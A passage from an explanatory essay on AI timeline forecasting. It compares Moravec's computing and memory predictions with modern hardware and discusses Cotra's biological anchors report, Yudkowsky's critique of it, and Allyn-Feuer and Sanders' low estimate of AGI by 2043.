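The speeds are not strictly comparable, because the Virginia Tech test used 64-bit numbers and the V100's figure is for 16-bit ones. The graphics card also has to be installed in a computer, and shops may charge more or less than the launch price. Even so, by the mid-2020s about $1,000 could buy roughly the speed Moravec had forecast, if one FLOP counts as one instruction.

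Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He expected a machine that matched the brain to have about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS, or 1e14 bytes in total. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of that, so a program that stored as much as he thought the brain does would not fit on the card.

The four vision networks in the first table together need 7e12 FLOP/s, about 7% of what Moravec thought a humanlike robot would require. A home graphics card can therefore do enough arithmetic to name objects, locate them, outline them and track motion in live video. In 2026 some networks match people at comparing shapes across viewpoints and beat them on several kinds of distorted image. But Moravec's estimate of 1e14 was for matching human behaviour as a whole, and no robot does that with a $1,000 computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that robots were still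 much worse than human bodies and that basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort, though progress was encouraging. The most capable AI systems of 2026 run on data-centre chips that cost far more than $1,000.

The lack of such robots doesn't prove that 1e14 is too low, because the right software might not exist yet. More hardware hasn't produced them either, although by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4e17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. Moravec answered this kind of objection by arguing that anyone was unlikely to use a rare and expensive machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, and that AI improved as ordinary researchers got faster computers.

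He supported this with the history of software for reading printed text. In the late 1980s, these programs ran on computers of about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to train programs that manufacturers would copy into many robots. Developers now train and distribute neural networks in much the same way, so this part of his forecast has held up better than his date for humanlike robots.

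### Forecasting from the cost of training

Training a network takes far more computation than using it, so knowing which computer can run a trained network is little help in predicting when someone could afford to create it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used estimates for the brain to forecast the cost of training in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how large a network with human-level abilities might be, how much training it would need, and when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make that training affordable.

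The anchors are biological quantities that might indicate how much computation training requires. One is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up, about 1e24 FLOPs at Carlsmith's middle figure. Another is the computation performed by all the nervous systems that evolution produced on the way to the human brain. Jesse estimated 1e38 to 1e44 FLOPs for social insects alone. Suppose the largest affordable training run grows tenfold every three years. Moving across Carlsmith's whole range for the brain, from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would then change the forecast date by 12 years. Switching from one lifetime to 1e38 FLOPs would change it by 42 years, so the forecast depends more on which kind of learning counts as training than on the brain's computing power.

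In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reports that Cotra estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected her method but expected AI earlier. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

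Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much the brain uses tells us very little about when AI will arrive. He compares the argument to predicting AI from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected human-level AI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he makes his case through invented conversations, beginning with one with Moravec in 1988. Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010 in that dialogue, but the real Moravec recalled predicting a $10,000 machine with enough speed by about 2020 or 2030, so the dialogue makes his record look worse than his own account does.

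One reply is that Cotra was trying to set a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive, not to predict the year. If training a large network by a known brute-force method would probably work, then AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to do it, and a better method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and argues that a new method will probably arrive before the brute-force one becomes affordable, so the calculation is little help in predicting the actual date. An upper limit could still be useful to someone who thinks AI is centuries away, provided the brute-force method would work.

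Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the brain to argue for a much later date, but most of their pessimism doesn't come from their estimate for the brain. At 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, matching the brain would take a million to ten million V100s, at a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion. They gave a 16% chance that computing would cost less than $25 an hour per human equivalent by 2043, assuming that the necessary algorithms existed. They multiplied this by nine other probabilities, including ones for robot bodies, chip production and war, and got a 0.4% chance of AGI that could do most human work by then. Raising the 16% to 100% would increase the result only to 2.5%. If much lower computing needs also guaranteed enough chips and electricity, to which they gave 46%, the result would be about 5%.

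In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up, including her expectation that networks would keep improving with more computation, but that her central date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Most of the dates under discussion by then ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022. This change is in the direction Yudkowsky expected and is also consistent with treating her date in the 2050s as an upper limit. A lower estimate for the brain would not easily explain it, because reducing the brain's requirement from 1e15 to 1e13 FLOP/s would bring the date forward by only six years if affordable training runs grew tenfold every three years.
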